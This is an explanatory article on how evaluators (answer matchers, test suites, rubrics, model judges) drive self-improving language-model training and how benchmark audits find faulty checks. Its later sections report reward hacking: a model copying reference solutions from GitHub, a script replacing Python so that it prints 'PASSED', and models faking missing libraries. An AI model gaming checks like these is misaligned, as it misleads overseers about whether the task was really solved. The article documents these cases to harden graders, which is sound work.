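# Human-built evaluators in self-improving AI training and the limits they set

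## How a self-training loop uses an evaluator

A large language model gets most of its general knowledge from text people wrote. Developers then train it further on particular work such as mathematics, programming or office tasks, and much of that training uses text the model itself produces. The model attempts a task several times, an evaluator scores the attempts, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The adjusted model then makes the next set of attempts.

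Researchers call training of this kind self-improving. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) require that the loop run without continuing human annotation or correction, and that each round build on the output of earlier ones. Their definition allows outside parts such as verifiers and reward models. So "self" refers to the source of the training examples, which are the model's own attempts. These attempts go to an evaluator, which is anything that turns an attempt into a score. People used to label attempts one by one, but now they mostly write the tests, answer keys and judging instructions that the evaluator applies.

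Outside judgement enters the loop mainly through the evaluator. It also enters through the tasks, which people choose, and through the starting model, which retains whatever it absorbed from human writing. Developers sometimes add worked examples before the loop begins, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with a few thousand of them for its reasoning model R1. Once the loop is running, though, only the score separates a good attempt from a bad one. The company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), accordingly describes the reward as the source of the training signal.

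### One turn of the loop

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores on its own behaviour. The policy is the model being trained, which produces attempts at tasks. An attempt is one complete output on one task, also called a rollout, sample or completion. A task is an instruction and its evaluator, and many tasks also need an environment, the software setting in which the policy acts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and environment-building startups for the research organisation Epoch AI, give several examples. In one, the environment is a code repository with a bug, and the evaluator runs the test suite. In another, the environment is a copy of the Airbnb website, the instruction is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on given dates, and the evaluator checks the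 answer.

Both of those evaluators are executable checks, programs such as test suites, answer matchers or proof checkers. Developers can also use a model judge, a language model that scores attempts, often against a rubric (a list of weighted written criteria). They can also train a separate reward model to predict scores, or ask a person to score the attempts.

One turn then goes like this:

1. The training program draws a task from its stock, say a competition problem whose answer is 204.
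2. The policy attempts the problem several times. A language model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so the attempts differ, and some may reach 204 while others go astray.
3. The evaluator scores every attempt. An answer matcher compares the final number with 204 and returns 1 or 0.
4. An update rule changes the policy's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the higher-scoring attempts become more probable.
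5. The training program draws another task, and the changed policy attempts it.

DeepSeek used about 5.3 million scored attempts to produce R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained without any worked examples. Each of the 10,400 updates used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each. Programs scored the attempts by comparing mathematical answers with a key, running code against test cases, and checking that the policy had put its reasoning between the right markers. A single attempt could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to twice that, but the policy received only a mark for correctness and a mark for format. Over the run, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

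In real runs, an update can use attempts from a slightly out-of-date policy. DeepSeek's policy wrote 8,192 attempts at a time, which the training program split into 16 batches, so the later updates in each round used attempts written before the earlier updates.

### Filter and imitate

The simpler of the two common updates throws away the attempts that the evaluator rejects and trains the policy to reproduce the rest. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that needs only a model to generate samples and a mechanism to score them. The policy, a PaLM 2 model from Google, wrote many solutions to each problem. A binary check kept the correct ones, the researchers fine-tuned the model on those, and the fine-tuned model generated the next batch. They restarted the fine-tuning from the original model each round to limit how far the policy drifted from it.

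Self-training beat fine-tuning on human-written solutions in competition mathematics and introductory programming. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, which Singh and colleagues attributed to possible overfitting on a small set of problems (7,500 in mathematics and 2,342 in programming).

The method has many names, including rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used and least documented in its field. It trains the model to imitate demonstrations, using the same loss function that developers use with human demonstrations, but the model produces the demonstrations itself. Laboratories like the method partly because it is easy to run. One startup founder told Barber and Denain that trailing laboratories tend to choose it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. It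 can also work from a single good attempt, whereas reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores.

### Comparing attempts within a group

Unlike filter-and-imitate, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) makes use of failures. DeepSeek's researchers introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), Bay and Yearick still call it the workhorse of training on checkable reasoning tasks.

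A raw score is hard to interpret alone. A 1 on a problem that the policy nearly always solves carries little news, and a 1 on a problem that it nearly always fails carries a lot. Older methods handled this with a second neural network, often as large as the policy, that predicted the expected score. GRPO drops the second network and uses the other attempts at the same task. For a group of G attempts with scores r_1 to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

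A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

that is, the score minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of every token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it for an attempt with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. (Most implementations also limit how far one update can move the policy.)

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times and the evaluator accepts three attempts, scoring those 1 and the other five 0. The mean score is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, or about 0.484. Each accepted attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each rejected one has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. Filter-and-imitate would train on the three accepted attempts with equal weight and ignore the other five.

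The same arithmetic for other outcomes:

| Accepted out of 8 | Mean score | Standard deviation | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none accepted | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none rejected |

A lone success among seven failures gets a large push, as does a lone failure among seven successes. These figures use a standard deviation computed by dividing by G. Some code divides by G − 1 instead, which would change +1.29 to +1.21. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention.

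Because the formula subtracts the mean and rescales, the advantages depend only on how the scores within a group compare with each other. An evaluator that returns 1 and −1 gives the same advantages as one that returns 1 and 0. If all eight scores are equal, as in the first and last rows of the table, every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers put a small floor under it to avoid dividing by zero. All eight advantages are then zero, and the policy learns nothing from the group, whether the attempts were all right or all wrong.

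Often, all the attempts in a group succeed or all fail, and the group produces no update. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, this happens to a group of G attempts with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that probability is less than 1% if the policy solves the problem half the time and about 66% if it solves it 5% of the time. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to about 215,000 mathematics problems for which another team had recorded how often an 8-billion-parameter Llama model succeeded. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would produce no update. About 11% would produce none at any group size, since the model had solved them in all or none of its 64 recorded attempts.

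Developers deal with this in two ways. One is to choose tasks of suitable difficulty. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested retiring a task at around 70%. The other is to discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced this step under the name dynamic sampling. When the researchers added it after their other changes to the training recipe, the score on the 2024 AIME went from 42 to 50, but this gain does not show what the step would do alone. Dynamic sampling also requires generating more attempts, and the practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the discarded ones still use computing time.

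Despite GRPO's popularity, it is not fully settled whether it learns more than filter-and-imitate from the same scores. *DeepSeekMath* reported that GRPO did better, but its GRPO runs used a trained reward model while filter-and-imitate used a plain correctness rule, so the evaluator differed as well as the update. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on accepted attempts came close to GRPO, and traced most of GRPO's advantage to leaving out tasks on which every attempt failed. The cleanest test is in *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), where both methods trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the same prompts with the same checker, and GRPO won by 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points. Running filter-and-imitate for three rounds instead of one closed about 30% of the largest gap. Fresh attempts therefore seem to explain part of the difference, and the use of failures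 probably explains some of the rest, though these last results come from one synthetic counting task.

Under either update, the policy can learn only from its own attempts, so if it never produces a correct solution, the evaluator has nothing to accept. *DeepSeekMath* reports a sign of this limit. Training improved the majority answer over many attempts but did not change the chance that at least one of them was right, so the loop seems to have mainly promoted solutions the policy could already produce. Singh and colleagues saw both measures improve with filter-and-imitate, so the pattern is not universal.

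### Errors and gaps in the score

Everything so far takes the score at face value, and evaluators make mistakes. A false positive is a wrong attempt that the evaluator accepts, for instance a program that passes the tests but fails on an input that no test covers. A false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects, such as the answer 0.5 where the key has 1/2 and the matcher compares characters. Take 200 attempts, with counts invented for illustration:

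| | Correct attempts | Wrong attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator accepts | 72 | 18 (false positives) | 90 |
| Evaluator rejects | 8 (false negatives) | 102 | 110 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The training program has access only to the right-hand column, which shows 90 attempts accepted and 110 rejected. To fill in the other two columns, someone has to determine more reliably which attempts were correct, usually by carefully checking a sample.

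Youden's index, J, summarizes the table in one number, the share of correct attempts the evaluator accepts minus the share of wrong attempts it accepts. Here, J = 72/80 − 18/120 = 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75. A perfect evaluator has J = 1, and one that accepts everything, rejects everything or decides by coin toss has J = 0. J is negative when the evaluator accepts a larger share of wrong attempts than of correct ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of noisy evaluators on J because, in its model, the sign of J determines whether training helps or harms.

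Accuracy is a poorer guide than J. The evaluator in the table scores 174 of the 200 attempts correctly, or 87%, but one that rejected everything would still score 60% correctly while giving the policy nothing to learn from. Even when J stays the same, the quality of the accepted attempts can change with the mix of correct and wrong attempts. In the table, a fifth of the accepted attempts are wrong. If the same evaluator were given harder tasks, on which only 20 of 200 attempts are correct, it would accept 18 correct attempts and 27 wrong ones at the same rates. J would still be 0.75, but 60% of the attempts used for filter-and-imitate training would be wrong.

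These counts describe reliability, which is how often the evaluator correctly scores what it was built to score. Coverage is which tasks, and which qualities of an attempt, it can score at all. An answer matcher may be almost perfectly reliable about final answers without checking whether the reasoning behind them is sound. Whether accepting a badly reasoned solution counts as a scoring error or a gap in coverage depends on what "correct" means. When Singh and colleagues showed the model the right answer and asked for a solution that led to it, they got many more solutions with correct answers and faulty reasoning. They call these false positives, which they are if the aim is sound reasoning, but the matcher made no error if the aim is only the right answer.

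R1-Zero's evaluator scored correctness and format but not readability. The policy became very good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek's researchers added a score for the proportion of words in the intended language and accepted a slight loss in performance.

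## From labelling outputs to writing evaluators

Since 2022, developers have used several kinds of human judgement to train language models, and a single human decision has come to affect more of a model's attempts. Developers no longer use the two 2022 methods described below in full, but later systems, including DeepSeek's R1, reuse parts of them.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for relying less on human supervision. Expert labels are expensive and hard to collect in bulk, and once a model approaches human ability in a field, human feedback may carry too little information to improve it further. Writing an evaluator eases both problems, because a test suite costs little to rerun and a programmer can often test a program that would have been very hard to write.

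### Demonstrations and rankings, 2022

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3, which continued text, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions. The company hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations (answers for the model to imitate) for 12,725 training prompts, some of which were variations on one instruction. They also ranked four to nine of the model's outputs for each of 33,207 prompts. Ranking four outputs gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36, so the contractors supplied roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons.

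OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on the demonstrations. It then trained a reward model on the comparisons, so that the difference between two outputs' scores predicted how likely a labeller was to prefer one to the other. During reinforcement learning, the reward model scored the policy's attempts at 31,144 unlabelled prompts. So even in 2022, people judged only a sample of outputs beforehand, and a model extended their judgements to the attempts made inside the loop.

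Those judgements were noisy. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of the labellers they had learned from, and 69.6% accurate for other labellers.

The contractors also worked from written instructions that set out which qualities mattered most. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness for the training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first for the final evaluation.

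### Written principles, 2022

Later that year, Anthropic replaced the labels for harmlessness with a list of 16 principles, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) describe in *Constitutional AI* as fairly ad hoc. One is to choose the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say."

To make each label, the researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and one principle drawn at random, and had it choose between the responses in a multiple-choice question. They recorded the probability the model gave each choice, and did this for 182,831 pairs. They then trained a preference model (a reward model that learns from comparisons) on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and used its scores for reinforcement learning.

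People therefore stopped labelling harm but continued labelling helpfulness. They also wrote 42,496 of the prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels for both qualities. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, though. Anthropic had earlier asked workers to choose the more harmless response, which probably taught its older models to be evasive. In the new tests, it asked workers to prefer a response that engaged with the question when both were equally harmless.

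### Answer checks, 2025

For mathematics and programming, DeepSeek's researchers replaced judgements of individual attempts with answer keys and test cases. They avoided learned reward models for these subjects because they had found that policies learn to exploit them in long training runs. In the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the model's reasoning ability to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power, rather than large-scale annotation.

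That conclusion covers only part of R1. Rules could not score general requests, so the researchers trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 pairs of responses judged by DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, they asked V3 about each pair four times, shuffling the order of the responses because a judge may favour whichever comes first, and kept only pairs with a clear enough difference in score. The safety model learned from 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines. Like Anthropic, DeepSeek used a model to do much of the labelling, but its reward models still relied on labels.

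### Expert rubrics and simulated workplaces, 2025 and 2026

Developers also want models that can do office work, where there is often no single answer to match. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, a developer who wants better slide decks might buy a working copy of PowerPoint with a rubric for grading the decks. The vendor might hire management consultants and professional designers to write the rubric or grade sample decks. For programming, vendors buy companies' code repositories, which include old bugs and the engineers' fixes. The model then receives the code from before a fix, and the evaluator tests whether the model has found the bug.

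Outsiders know less about this stage than about the earlier ones, because vendors sell the material privately and laboratories choose what to publish. Counts like those for InstructGPT are hard to find. The kind of work people do is clear enough, however. A designer who might once have ranked individual slide decks now writes criteria that a model judge can apply to any number of them.

### When one decision scores thousands of attempts

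If an InstructGPT contractor misranked an output, the mistake affected the comparisons for one prompt out of 33,207. A wrong entry in R1-Zero's answer key would have done more damage, because the average entry scored about 26 attempts (16 each time a question came up, over 1.6 passes through the questions). A fault in the answer matcher could have affected every mathematics question. If it affected 1% of the run's roughly 5.3 million attempts, it would give about 53,000 wrong scores.

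These wrong scores would also tend to err in the same direction. When labellers make unrelated mistakes, a reward model trained on many labels can average out some of the noise. A matcher that rejects 0.5 because the answer key has 1/2 makes the same mistake every time, so training pushes the policy towards writing fractions. That does little harm, but if a test suite never tries empty input, training would likewise favour programs that fail on it.

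Labels can share an error too. The evasiveness of Anthropic's older models seems to have come from one bad instruction repeated across thousands of labels. Bai and colleagues changed the instruction for their new tests, but the human-labelled preference model they used for comparison was still trained on the old data.

Their written principles were easier to fix. With too much training, the constitutional models became preachy and told users things like "you are valid, valued, and cared for." The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction, and this seemed to help, though they did not measure by how much. They had used principles partly so that they could change the objective without collecting new human labels. If someone notices an error in an evaluator, the correction affects as many attempts as the error did.

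ChinaTalk describes vendors selling the same environment to several laboratories, so one badly written rubric could affect models from competing developers. But repeated sales may also filter out bad environments. Chinese laboratories reportedly look for products that American laboratories have already bought, because first versions often have bugs or reward the wrong behaviour.

### How far improvement tracks the evaluator

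The broadest attempt to compare evaluators across this literature is a survey of 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, sort the papers partly by who validates an improvement, and distinguish three degrees of human involvement:

- With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change, as when a programmer approves code that a model has written.
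- With a human on the loop, an automatic signal drives the improvement, while people audit the results and decide what to deploy.
- In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all the papers fall into the middle group. We cannot tell from the degrees who wrote the evaluator, because a closed loop could run on tests that people wrote years earlier.

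Chen and colleagues also rank the signals that can drive a loop, from most to least reliable:

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Apply to few tasks |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Wrong programs can pass |
| Learned judges | Reward models, prompted model judges | Limited by the judge's own competence, and open to exploitation |
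| Intrinsic signals | The model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | Easiest to game |

Evaluators lower in the table are less reliable but cover more tasks. A proof checker needs a formal statement, whereas a model can output a confidence estimate for anything. In the history above, developers have moved both up and down the table. InstructGPT and Constitutional AI used learned judges, and R1-Zero moved up to answer checks and tests. With rubrics for slide decks, developers return to learned judges, because no program can check most of what makes a deck good.

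The survey's main observation is that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google systems that search for better programs, use signals from the top two levels. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve found faster code for Google's own computing systems. At the other end of the ranking, the study *The Mirror Loop* had models from three providers criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, and a single verification step in the third round raised it again. The experiment measured how much the revisions changed, not how good they were, so it supports the bottom of the ranking only indirectly.

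Chen and colleagues call the pattern qualitative and "not a measured law," and their survey includes cases that don't fit it well. One method, Self-Verified Distillation, starts with unlabelled questions and lets the model filter its own solutions, yet it improved performance in mathematics, science and programming. Weak signals can evidently support some progress, at least for a while.

Improvement is also easier to demonstrate at tasks with a good test, whatever signal the training used. For example, it would be hard to show that a system had become a better judge of research ideas. In the first version of the survey, Chen and colleagues suggested that verifiers that are easy to use also attract researchers, because experiments with them are quick to run and publish. Some of the apparent link between evaluator quality and improvement could therefore come from what people can measure and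 choose to study.

The survey reports several other limits. It covers only a sample of papers, and its caps on each search favour recent and busy topics; 74% of the papers date from 2026. A single annotator classified them using keyword rules and manual corrections. About 54 of the 379 papers from a second round of searches were largely off topic, and the survey includes them in its counts but does not use them as evidence. It also misses any work that leading laboratories have not published. The survey therefore gives a good picture of recent activity, but it is at best moderate evidence that better evaluators cause more improvement.

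### What people still decide

Even a fully automatic run rests on choices that someone made before it started or will make once it ends. The systems above show what these choices look like in practice:

- Someone decides which tasks matter. OpenAI drew most of its ranking prompts from customers, limited each user to 200, and ended up with data that was about 96% English.
- Someone defines success. DeepSeek scored only the final summary of a response for helpfulness, but the whole response, reasoning included, for safety.
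- Someone sets how strict the evaluator is. When Anthropic's model judge reasoned step by step, it became almost certain of every choice. The researchers squeezed its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%, since otherwise the policy learned to give extreme responses.
- Someone chooses when to audit. Anthropic collected more than 18,000 crowdworker comparisons to test 24 versions of its models.
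- Someone decides when to retire an evaluator. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. Environments also lose value as models outgrow them, according to ChinaTalk.

Models are starting to take over parts of this work. They already write many training tasks, as they did for Anthropic in 2022. Chen and colleagues also describe A-Evolve-Training, a system that ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop. Partway through, its development score kept setting records while an external score did not change. The system detected the mismatch and began to count a high development score against a candidate. That comes close to retiring an evaluator without human help, but people had set the objective, and the system needed the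 external score to detect the problem.

Choosing the objective may be the hardest decision to hand over. The ranking of signals assumes that someone has already picked a target, and a loop with an excellent evaluator can keep getting better at something no longer worth doing. In the first version of their survey, Chen and colleagues treated setting research directions as the same problem as verification. In the revised version, they separate judging a proposed direction, which a benchmark can test, from deciding which questions to consider. The revised version is more convincing, because a better checker helps people with the first task but does little to help with the second.

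### Where item labels survive

People still label individual attempts to check whether an evaluator works. Before relying on a model to judge harm, Anthropic's researchers wrote 438 comparisons in which the better answer was known and measured how often models chose it. SoundnessBench, a more recent benchmark, tests research judgement in the same way, using 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from conference submissions and the original reviewers' soundness scores. Chen and colleagues report that all twelve leading models tested on it were too optimistic, which nobody could have learned from the models' scores alone.

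Labels also help when reasonable judges disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed less than three-quarters of the time, and its researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room and amended confusing instructions. Automatic evaluators can disagree too. If a program passes its tests but a model judge rejects it, a person may have to read the program to find out which evaluation is wrong. The resulting label settles that case, and it may also lead someone to add a missing test or rewrite a criterion, which changes the score of every later attempt it applies to.

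## Building tests, answer checks and simulated environments

Whoever writes an executable check has to decide in advance what a successful attempt will look like and describe it in a form a program can test. If the description is too loose, wrong attempts pass, and if it is too narrow, correct attempts fail. Both problems affect every kind of check, but their causes depend on whether the program compares answers, runs code or inspects an application.

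### Matching an answer

To build an answer matcher, a person writes a question, a reference answer and a rule for deciding whether another answer is equivalent. The matcher finds the final answer in the attempt, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference. Barber and Denain describe an environment that copies the Bloomberg terminal, a financial data service. The policy has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the evaluator compares its figures with the correct ones.

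Builders can avoid many false negatives, such as the earlier example of 0.5 being marked wrong against 1/2, by accepting equivalent forms and small rounding differences. However, a looser rule may also accept wrong answers, and any rule will accept a lucky guess.

The right tolerance can be hard to choose, especially in science. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took correct outputs for 40 tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench-Science and damaged them in known ways, for example by adding noise or shuffling rows. The graders for 35 tasks accepted no clearly wrong output. Of the other five, one accepted a map after Rajan multiplied its values by 1.34. Another accepted tables with "not a number" in place of the answers, because it checked only each table's row count and minimum value. Rajan wrote fixes for four of the five graders, but fixing the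 map's grader requires a specialist to decide how large an error a legitimate method may make.

### Running tests on code

For code, a person writes tests, which are short programs that run the policy's code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. Many coding benchmarks and training sets use a format that SWE-bench introduced in 2023. Each task comes from a real bug report and the reference patch, the change the project's engineers made to fix the bug. The policy receives the report and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its patch must pass tests that failed before the fix, without breaking others that already passed.

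Engineers usually wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, so a typical false negative is a patch that works but differs from theirs in some detail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that experts had screened for such faults. The task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, use type hints when it draws diagrams. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description doesn't mention, so a working patch that uses another name fails with an import error. In another task, the description covers one bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three.

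A typical false positive is a patch that does only what the tests cover. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks for a cache, which stores data that a program is likely to need again. The tests cover only error handling, so a cache that never saves or returns anything passes.

### Inspecting an application

For office tasks, a person writes the starting files, an instruction and the conditions that the finished work must meet. The policy works in a copy of the application by clicking and typing. A program then reads the application's files or internal settings and checks whether the work meets the conditions. In a spreadsheet task that Barber and Denain describe, the policy turns raw data into a pivot table of revenue by region, and the evaluator compares the result with a reference solution.

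Such a check could give a false negative if the policy put a correct table on a new sheet but the program looked only at the original one. A false positive is likely when the program tests for something that tends to accompany success, such as a file with the right name, without reading the file's contents. The copy of the application can also be faulty. One laboratory researcher complained to Barber and Denain that builders have a model quickly generate buggy copies of websites that are useless for training.

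### Building one coding task

Dan and colleagues document the steps in unusual detail because they had to redo many of them. They reviewed all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified, with 23 engineers who worked for 404 hours. One task is to give vuls, a program that scans computers for security problems, a way to list the applications on a Mac.

The builder first puts the code, as it stood just before the engineers' fix, into a container, a package of software that behaves the same on any machine. The container must not include the fix. Code repositories keep a history of every change, and a researcher told Barber and Denain that a model may cheat by looking up later versions. Dan and colleagues removed this history and cut off internet access after a leading model copied the reference solutions to 351 tasks from GitHub, where the projects publish their code.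 With GitHub blocked, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

The instruction has to state every behaviour the tests check, without explaining how to program it. The vuls tests include an application whose name is unreadable, in a folder called Sample.app, and they pass only if the result is "Sample". The original instruction did not mention dropping ".app", and even included a request to preserve names exactly, so policies that returned "Sample.app" failed. No system had solved the task before Dan and colleagues added the missing detail. All five systems they tested afterwards solved it.

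An instruction can also reveal too much. In another task, the instruction named the function to change and the block of code inside it, so the engineers rewrote it to describe only how the program should report an encryption error.

To write the tests, the builder needs inputs that an incomplete patch would handle wrongly and expected results that follow from the instruction. The builder also lists which tests count towards the score. In 16 of the tasks that Dan and colleagues discarded, this list included a whole file of tests, so a correct patch would be rejected if an unrelated test in the file failed.

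When Dan and colleagues edited a task's instruction, they asked an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch to solve the task from the edited instruction alone. They released the edit only if that engineer's solution passed the tests. A pass shows that the instruction contains enough information to solve the task and that the tests accept at least one solution written without seeing the reference patch.

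Next, the policy attempts the task many times, to see whether its pass rate reaches the 2 or 3% that several of Barber and Denain's interviewees want. A pass rate of zero may mean that the task is too hard for the current policy or that it is impossible. One founder said that a blind solve rules out the second explanation. Dan and colleagues repaired 27 instructions in tasks for which they had earlier results. Every system had failed 18 of those tasks before the repair, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them. A builder may still want some tasks with a pass rate of zero, alongside others at 5% or 30%, because the policy can learn to solve them as training continues.

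A policy can also pass a test without solving the task, so the builder looks for ways this could happen. One interviewee told Barber and Denain that soundness matters most: "high reward must mean the task was actually solved, not hacked." SWE-Bench Pro originally ran its tests in the same container that the policy had just used. A script got full marks without fixing anything by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Dan and colleagues now copy the policy's patch into a fresh container and run the tests there. This also defeats policies that fake a missing software library outside their patch, as models from Google and Anthropic did in a few runs. A fake library inside the patch would be copied with it, so the researchers search patches for fake libraries separately.

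Each discovery sends the builder back to an earlier step, and one founder told Barber and Denain that guarding against reward hacking takes "many many iterations". In SWE-Bench Pro, an automated audit flagged 387 tasks, and engineers revised them in batches until about 700 of the 731 passed. Two more audits then flagged 200 tasks, of which the team repaired 68, left 43 unchanged and discarded 89. Most of the discarded tasks had faulty tests or grading files. The team refused to weaken a test to fit an instruction, because that would change what the benchmark measured.

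### Testing the check

Builders test a check by running it on attempts whose quality they already know. The check should accept a finished solution and reject both the untouched starting state and deliberately wrong solutions.

Dan and colleagues ran the grader on both the starting state and the reference solution for all 642 tasks in their final set. This check takes little effort and exposes graders that crash or accept everything. It would not have exposed the flaw in the pylint tests, which correctly reject the original code and accept the reference patch.

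Wrong solutions and the tests that block them take more work to prepare. Rajan had a language model write extra tests to catch known wrong patches, then ran each test on the reference patch. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, the reference patch failed 65. Some of these tests contained ordinary programming errors, and others expected the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. In an earlier run without this safeguard, a model judge counted seven of eight weak tasks as repaired only by reading the tests, but running them confirmed just one.

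A stricter test suite can also reject more patches that are correct. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes SWE-ABS, a project that used the reference patches to strengthen the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Before the main evaluation, the project's researchers inspected all 500 tasks, found 53 with new tests that depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and revised or removed those tests. The strengthened suite then rejected about a fifth (2,184) of 11,041 patches that had previously passed.

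A builder can find false negatives directly by running the check on a correct solution that differs from the reference. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) does this for SWE-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. Two models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, read the tests and flagged any requirement that a correct patch might fail. For each flagged requirement, coding agents wrote a patch that followed the instruction but differed from the reference patch on that point, then ran the tests on it. The paper concludes that the tests reject a correct patch in 1,091 of the 2,265 tasks (48%). The two models agreed on this for 963 of those tasks and disagreed on the other 128.

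Running the patch shows that the tests reject it, but a model still has to judge whether the patch follows a possibly vague instruction. The true share could therefore be lower than 48%, though both models agreed on 963 tasks, or 43% of the total. The researchers also tried to repair the instructions by adding missing requirements without revealing the solutions, but only 184 of 588 attempts succeeded.

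### When a model writes the checks

Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents*, had GPT-5.5 write both the tasks and the checks for desktop applications. They started with 100 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark for models that operate a computer. Over four rounds, GPT-5.5 made the tasks harder and updated the checks to match.

The researchers gave each application an adapter, a program that exports the application's state in a standard format. GPT-5.5 then splits an instruction into separate requirements and looks for a part of the exported state that would show whether each one holds. If it can't find one, it must record the gap and may not substitute a weaker test, such as whether a file exists. It then writes a small check for each effect it can observe. Across 962 tasks, it wrote an average of 4.8 checks per task and covered 92.5%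 of the requirements.

Each check must reject the starting state, accept a finished state, and reject a state prepared with the error the check is meant to catch. To keep a model from confirming its own assumptions, one agent independently produces the finished state while another writes the checks. The agent that writes the checks then judges whether the finished state satisfies the instruction, without seeing how it was produced, and the other agent looks for missing or unnecessary checks.

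The researchers themselves also judged 400 attempts by the model Kimi-K2.6. They agreed with the checks on 84% of attempts, and agreement rose from 81% to 89% over the four rounds. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.64. Most disagreements came from adapters that left out part of an application's state, requirements that had no check, and checks that read the wrong part of the state.

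That is a good result for model-written checks, but the system is for evaluation, and gaps in the checks would matter more in training. Wang and colleagues keep a task if its checks can soundly verify at least one meaningful effect, so some requirements may have no check. This is fairly harmless when they compare several models on the same checks, but a policy in training could get full marks while ignoring every unchecked requirement. The model that wrote the checks also worked within limits set by the researchers, since the adapters, difficulty scales and validation rules stayed the same in every round.

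### How often published suites fail

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-Bench Pro in July, publishing the second audit as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The first reports faults that make correct patches fail, and the second also counts tests that let incomplete patches pass. Rajan looked only for tests that accept wrong patches, in SWE-bench Verified and in R2E-Gym, a public collection of training tasks. The percentages have different denominators:

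| Audit | Tasks behind the percentage | Share with a fault | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model did not reliably solve them | 59.4% | Tests reject correct patches |
| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | All 731 public tasks, of which 286 had a detailed review | 27.4% or 34.1%, depending on the reviewers | Tests or instructions are unfair, or tests are too weak |
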